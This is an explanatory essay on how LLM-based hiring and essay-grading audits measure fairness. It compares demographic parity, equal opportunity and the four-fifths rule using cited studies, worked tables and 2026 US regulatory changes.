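In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined whether the best possible predictor would have equal error rates in different groups. They considered six ways groups can differ. The best predictor was guaranteed to have equal true and false positive rates in only one of these cases, and only if it ignored group membership. In that case, the groups differ in how common the outcome is, but people with the same outcome have the same mix of characteristics in each group. Collecting more data wouldn't guarantee equal rates in the other cases, because the result already assumes the best possible predictor.

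Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match one group's distribution of scores or other characteristics, then comparing that group's actual results with the reweighted ones. Reweighting the population in the table above so that 30% of people are at 0.8 and 70% at 0.3 gives a true positive rate of 0.24/0.45, or 53%. This equals B's rate, so the distribution of scores explains the entire difference. In American census data, controlling for people's recorded characteristics explained more of the racial differences in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

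A badly fitted model can pass this check too. Choosing what to control for also requires assumptions about why the groups differ. The method treats the labels as unbiased, so it can't correct for raters who undervalue a group.

Infra-marginality shouldn't affect the résumé task of Cyberey and colleagues if every group gets the same mix of résumés, but it probably affects the essay task. A qualified essay can rank anywhere from the median to the top, while the simulation selects as few as one in ten. If one group's qualified essays mostly had ratings in the 80s and another's in the 60s, a perfectly accurate grader would produce a large ΔEO. A bias metric could fail to predict this gap without missing any unfair treatment.

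### Résumé pairs with a built-in answer

An auditor can invent applicants whose relative qualifications are known from how they were made, instead of asking someone to rate applicants. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues started from 186 job advertisements, most of them in technology. Language models listed each job's required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the requirements. Removing one to three required qualifications made the applicant weaker, and adding one to three preferred ones made the applicant stronger. To create equally qualified pairs, the researchers reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications, and signalled different races or genders through names, or through awards and memberships.

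They then had nine models choose between the two applicants or abstain. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which a model chooses the better applicant. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains. The first two columns of results in the table give a range because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote some of the résumés and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote others.

| Model | Better applicant chosen, one qualification apart | Better applicant chosen, three apart | Abstained, equal software engineers | Abstained, equal nurse practitioners |
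|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% | 99% |

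Claude Sonnet 4 did best on unequal pairs, averaging 96%. Models made more mistakes when only one qualification differed, which Castleman and colleagues suspect is common among applicants for competitive jobs. Most mistakes were abstentions, with a median share of 93%.

Several models often chose between equal applicants instead of abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B abstained less than a third of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among the three answers. Abstention generally became rarer when an award or membership made the group explicit. But frequent abstention alone doesn't show that a model recognises equality. Llama 3.3 70B abstained in nearly all equal pairs, which would rank it among the best in an audit of equal pairs only, but it also abstained in about half of the unequal pairs with one difference.

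When the models had to choose between equally qualified applicants, they generally chose white men least often. GPT-5 chose almost evenly, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, even though it was accurate when one applicant was better qualified. For software engineering jobs, the pattern reportedly reversed once models could abstain, and they chose white applicants more often than Black ones. This reversal is doubtful because the published race figures for that job are identical to the gender figures for all nine models, which suggests a copying error.

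The pairs can also be used to measure something similar to ΔEO, which is how often a better applicant is not chosen over a weaker one from another group. The published failure rates range from 39% when the weaker applicant is a white man to 46% when the weaker applicant is a Black woman. These rates are hard to interpret because the models chose the better applicant in about 83% of unequal pairs overall, which implies a failure rate of only about 17%.

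### Limits of constructed truth

The construction replaces the rater's opinion with the employer's list of qualifications, which may itself be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel recount that in 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The US Supreme Court found in 1971 that the requirement had little to do with job performance. A test built from Duke Power's list would have counted the applicant with the diploma as better qualified.

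Some of the models' mistakes are also open to dispute. In one pair, the stronger résumé differed by a sentence about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models abstained. A recruiter might reasonably ignore that sentence. In another pair, the job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One applicant had a degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. If the second applicant had enough experience, both would have met the requirement.

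Synthetic résumés may also be easier to compare than real ones. When the researchers instead used résumés adapted from real ones that software engineers had posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by 9 percentage points on average. It fell by 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 29 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Despite these limits, constructed résumés could improve on GPT-3.5's three levels in a simulation like that of Cyberey and colleagues. If each résumé in a pool had all the qualifications of the one below it and at least one more, the job advertisement would determine the best *k* applicants, and an auditor could calculate ΔEO among them without a rater. Such pools would leave out harder comparisons, such as long experience against a better degree, where a name may matter most and this method provides no correct answer.

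## What an observed selection gap can and cannot stand for

An auditor can calculate ΔDP without a trustworthy record of who is qualified. The same number may then be used to support three different claims: a forecast that the model would produce this gap if people used it, a judgement that the gap measures how unfairly the model treats a group, and a target under which the best model is the one whose gap is zero.

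Chen and colleagues make all three claims. They make the forecast when they describe bias scores as predictions of the gaps that would follow from a model's decisions. In their plots of model rankings, they call the order by ΔDP the "true rank order", and they credit RB with identifying the least biased model and so minimising potential harm. Yet their background section mentions the objection that demographic parity can count a perfectly accurate predictor as unfair.

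A simulated selection gap can be good evidence of unequal treatment even when it poorly predicts the gap in real hiring. Suppose that, in a simulation, a Black man's name lowers his chance of an interview by 7 percentage points when the résumé is the same. If the Black applicants for a real job happen to have stronger résumés than the white applicants, the employer may see no gap.

### Assigned names and real writers

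ΔDP means different things in the two tasks. In the résumé task, if the researchers assigned names without regard to résumé quality, ΔDP estimates how the name affects an applicant's chances in such a pool. A name has no bearing on whether someone can do the job, so a gap well outside the range expected by chance is evidence of unfair treatment, and zero is a reasonable target, at least among models that choose equally good candidates.

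This reading is provisional, because the paper doesn't describe how the researchers allotted the résumés. If they gave each applicant one at random, two groups' totals of high-level résumés over 1,800 rounds would typically differ by about 28. Even if a high-level résumé raised the chance of selection by 60 percentage points, that difference would move the gap by only about one point, which is part of the ordinary sampling error. A fixed schedule would be more worrying, because it could repeatedly give one group the weaker résumés, as happened in part of the study by Vohra and Ravikiran. A count of the high-level résumés in each group would show whether the allotment was uneven.

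An essay gap, by contrast, may also reflect real differences in writing. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that word usage in the corpus differs between first-language speakers and learners. Suppose an accurate grader would select 20% of the essays by first-language speakers and 8% of those by Japanese students, a gap of 12 points. One model produces a gap of 15 points and another a gap of 2. The ideal ranking puts the second model far ahead, although its gap is 10 points from the accurate grader's and the first model's is only 3 points from it. RB's correlation of 0.94 with the essay gaps shows that it predicts them well, but not how much of those gaps is unfair.

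A researcher could bring the essay task closer to the résumé task by submitting the same essay several times and changing only the writer's stated nationality. The resulting gap would measure the effect of the stated nationality, but not any penalty the model gives to phrasing typical of Japanese learners, which may be the more important problem in real grading.

### Eighty places and two criteria

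When groups differ in qualification, ΔDP and ΔEO can't both be zero under accurate selection. For example, suppose an employer has 80 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 60 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B.

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | ΔDP | ΔEO | Qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 60 qualified | 20 qualified | +0.40 | 0 | 80 |
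| Equal rates, best applicants first | 40 qualified | 20 qualified, 20 unqualified | 0 | −0.33 | 60 |
| Both gaps closed | 39 qualified, 1 unqualified | 13 qualified, 27 unqualified | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Lottery (average result) | 24 qualified, 16 unqualified | 8 qualified, 32 unqualified | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Perfect selection takes 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so ΔDP is 0.40 even though every qualified person gets a place. If selection rates are equal instead, each group gets 40 places. All 20 qualified people in B then get places, but only 40 of the 60 in A do, so ΔEO is 40/60 − 20/20 = −0.33.

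The employer can close both gaps without a lottery, but only by turning away seven qualified members of B while hiring 27 unqualified ones from the same group. An auditor who checked only the two gaps would find nothing wrong.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyse a stricter condition, under which the groups must have the same selection rate among unqualified people too. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, TPR the selection rate among the qualified and FPR the rate among the unqualified, the group's overall selection rate is

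*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR.

When TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

ΔDP = (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) · (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a rule selects qualified people at one rate and unqualified people at another, whatever their group. The gap between two groups' selection rates is then zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the rule's two rates are the same, as in a lottery. In an invented example by Bargh and colleagues, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers would repay a mortgage on time. A bank preselects 70% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, whatever their age. It therefore preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones.

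The second factor, TPR − FPR, is also a measure of accuracy. With 60% of A and 20% of B qualified, ΔDP rises from 0 for random selection to 0.40 for perfect selection. If several models met this stricter condition, ranking them from smallest to largest ΔDP would put the least accurate model first.

### A lottery at the top of the ranking

In the résumé task, a lottery that ignored the résumés and picked two of the eight applicants in each pool at random would have an expected gap of zero on both measures, and any gap it showed would be sampling error. It would therefore normally come first in the ideal ranking. If some models also ignored the names, chance would decide the order among them and the lottery.

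Chen and colleagues originally called RB the Rank-Allocational-Based Bias Index, or RABBI. In a footnote on the name, they say they don't advocate King Solomon's proposal to cut a disputed baby in half, although it "does achieve well-defined fairness goals". The lottery also achieves a well-defined fairness goal, but that alone doesn't make it a good way to select candidates.

Publishing selection rates as well as the differences between them would reveal a model that selects at random. In a lottery for two places among eight applicants, qualified people from every group have a 25% chance of being selected. A perfectly accurate ranking would select about 66% of qualified applicants if each pool were drawn at random from the six résumés, two of which are at the high level. ΔEO is zero in both cases. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* criticises most earlier audits of résumé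 screening for comparing outcomes between groups without checking whether the model could identify the better candidate.

A selection gap of zero can also hide discrimination, because an employer can equalise selection rates while passing over more of one group's qualified people. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a related finding by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

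Trying to reduce a selection gap to zero can increase disparity instead. Narla tested software that sets different thresholds for different groups to close gaps, using data on criminal justice, lending, education and other fields. When the initial gap in selection rates was above 0.2, the software reduced disparity in nine of 14 cases. When it was below 0.05, the software increased disparity in three of four. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but a correction fitted to one sample can easily overshoot in the next when the initial gap is small.

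### Differences and ratios

Even people who agree that equal selection rates are the right standard can disagree about which of two gaps is larger, because a gap can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. If an employer selects 2% of one group and 4% of another, the difference is only 2 percentage points, but members of the first group are half as likely to be selected, a ratio of 0.5. If the employer selects 70% and 85%, the difference is 15 points and the ratio is 0.82, so this gap is larger by difference but smaller by ratio.

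Narla uses two conventions from fairness research, which treat a difference below 0.1 or a ratio of at least 0.8 as broadly acceptable. The first employer passes on the difference and fails on the ratio, while the second does the opposite. The two measures are connected by

difference = higher rate × (1 − ratio),

so the conventions coincide when the higher rate is 50%. Below that the ratio is stricter, and above it the difference is.

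The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. If an employer rejects 2% of one group and 4% of another, the selection rates are 98% and 96%, a ratio of 0.98, but members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected. The difference is 2 points whichever outcome the auditor counts.

In the résumé simulation, the choice between a difference and a ratio matters most when comparing quotas. Each pool has one applicant from each of eight groups, so the groups' selection rates add up to the number of places. They average 12.5% with one place and 62.5% with five. With one place, a 7-point gap could mean rates of 9% and 16%, a ratio of 0.56. With five, it could mean 59% and 66%, a ratio of 0.89. The same ΔDP would give an employer with one vacancy more reason to worry than an employer with five.

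However, ratios of small numbers are unstable. If 2% and 4% mean two and four people out of 100, selecting one more person from the first group would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the same rates would be clear evidence of a difference. A sensible audit would report both rates and the number of applicants in each group.

### The case for equal rates

Someone who favours equal selection rates can accept every number in the table of 80 places and still ask why only 20 of B's applicants were qualified. If past discrimination gave B's members worse schools, accurate selection passes that disadvantage on. It gives A three-quarters of the places, along with the experience that the next employer will ask for. If the 20 unqualified people hired from B under equal rates learn the job, B will have 40 qualified people next time instead of 20.

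This argument depends on the new employees learning. In lending, the effect could be the opposite, because someone who gets a loan and can't repay it may be worse off than before. So a person could accept the argument for trainee posts but reject it for mortgages.

Another argument is that ΔDP doesn't use qualification labels, so errors in those labels can't affect it. Bargh and colleagues think it can be realistic to assume labels are free of discrimination when they record something like loan repayment, but perhaps not when they record earlier hiring decisions. Not needing labels partly explains ΔDP's appeal to regulators. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, in its framework for judging algorithms that pick people for closer investigation, calls for comparing each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that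 these shares are equal for every group exactly when demographic parity holds.

Unequal access may also do harm whatever its cause. If 60 people in one community get jobs and 20 in another, the second community has less income even if the employer judged every applicant correctly. ΔDP measures that inequality, but ΔEO doesn't. Even if the inequality is harmful, the model may not be biased, and changing the model may not be the best remedy. Job training for applicants from the second community might do more. Bargh and colleagues suggest dealing with the causes of unequal base rates, because that would remove the conflict between the criteria.

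The 20 qualified people in A who lose their places to unqualified applicants have the strongest complaint against equal rates. They may have had nothing to do with the past injustice. Whether they should bear the burden of correcting it is a moral question that we can't settle by measuring ΔDP.

ΔDP also depends on who applies. Suppose the employer with perfect selection advertises in B's neighbourhoods and attracts another 100 applicants from B, ten of them qualified. The employer creates ten more places and hires the ten qualified applicants. B now has 30 people in work instead of 20, but its selection rate has fallen from 20% to 15%. ΔDP has therefore risen from 0.40 to 0.45, which would count as a loss of fairness if ΔDP were the only measure.

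### A gap as grounds for inquiry

American employment law has allowed a selection gap to count as evidence without treating it as proof of unfairness. The four-fifths rule, under which a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines also set out how employers could show that a procedure with an adverse impact was job-related and consistent with business necessity.

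In the example of 80 places, perfect selection has a ratio of 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, and would fail the rule, whose threshold is 0.8. The employer could then try to show that the qualification predicts who can do the job. Duke Power could not show this for its diploma requirement, but a bus company presumably could for a driving licence. The lottery has an expected ratio of 1, so it would normally pass. As Narla notes, the rule is an employment guideline that American lending law does not adopt, although researchers now apply the 0.8 threshold in many other fields.

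The rule is losing its official standing. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on law, concluded in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its parent department, the Justice Department, argued that the guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

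On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* adds that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) describes the measure as a final rule. The government's regulatory agenda had projected an effective date in January 2027 and stated that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. An American employer may therefore still have to defend a selection gap, but without the EEOC's rule of thumb for when a gap is large enough to matter.

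The Justice Department objects more to making the gap a target than to measuring it. If a gap alone brings legal trouble, an employer has an incentive to close it by any means, including choosing people by race. Allowing the employer to justify its procedure reduces that incentive, but validation costs money and its result is uncertain. A developer whose models are ranked by ΔDP has a similar incentive but no opportunity to justify the gap.

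New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers have had to publish the results since the city began enforcing the law in July 2023, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It is a city law, so the EEOC's vote doesn't repeal it.

### An audit of 10,000 hiring records

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) applied the four-fifths rule to about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. They compared nine language models with Match Score, a model made by their employer, the hiring-software company Eightfold.ai, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. Software removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and every model rated how well each candidate fitted the job. A candidate counted as selected if their score was at or above that model's median.

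Match Score's lowest ratio between racial groups was 0.957. Of the nine language models, DeepSeek R1 reached 0.809 and the other eight fell below 0.8. When the researchers divided candidates by both race and gender, Match Score's lowest ratio was 0.906 and all nine language models fell below 0.8. Match Score was also more accurate, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77 for the best language models.

The published rates for GPT-4o show how much depends on the form of the comparison.

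| Group | Selected | Ratio to Asian candidates | Difference from Asian candidates | Ratio to white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6% | 1 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Hispanic | 71.7% | 0.94 | 4.9 points | 1.05 |
| White | 68.5% | 0.89 | 8.1 points | 1 |
| Black | 65.9% | 0.86 | 10.7 points | 0.96 |
| Native American | 59.3% | 0.77 | 17.3 points | 0.87 |

The selection rate for Black candidates passes the four-fifths rule, but it differs from the rate for Asian candidates, the highest of any group, by more than the conventional limit of 0.1. The rate for Native American candidates fails both tests, although the 95% interval for its ratio, roughly 0.70 to 0.85, includes 0.8. If an auditor used white candidates as the comparison group instead, no ratio would fall below 0.8.

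The selected shares are well above one half because many candidates had exactly the median score and all of them counted as selected. The audit therefore describes a lenient first screening and can't show what would happen if an employer interviewed only the top few. The models' overall selection rates also differ, which affects the ratios.

Names can't have caused these gaps, because the models weren't given any. The gaps may come from other cues in the résumés, from differences in qualification or from the mix of jobs that each group applied for. The job mix is a real possibility because a single median is used for all jobs. If one group applies mostly for jobs in which everyone scores highly, its selection rate will be high even if the model treats all applicants for each job alike.

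Disparities in scoring rates correspond to ΔDP because the rates cover all candidates, qualified or not, although Anzenberg and colleagues describe the disparities as akin to equal opportunity differences. Match Score has good accuracy and nearly equal rates across groups, as one would expect if the groups were about equally successful. In that case, the language models' gaps would look more like errors. But Match Score has built-in safeguards against bias, which could have evened out its rates even if success differed between groups.

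Success rates by group and job would help distinguish these explanations. The records have a label for whether each candidate succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job, so the company could also calculate ΔEO. But that label records recruiters' choices. If recruiters saw Match Score while making those choices, the score's measured accuracy would be too high, and ΔEO would partly compare the model with itself.
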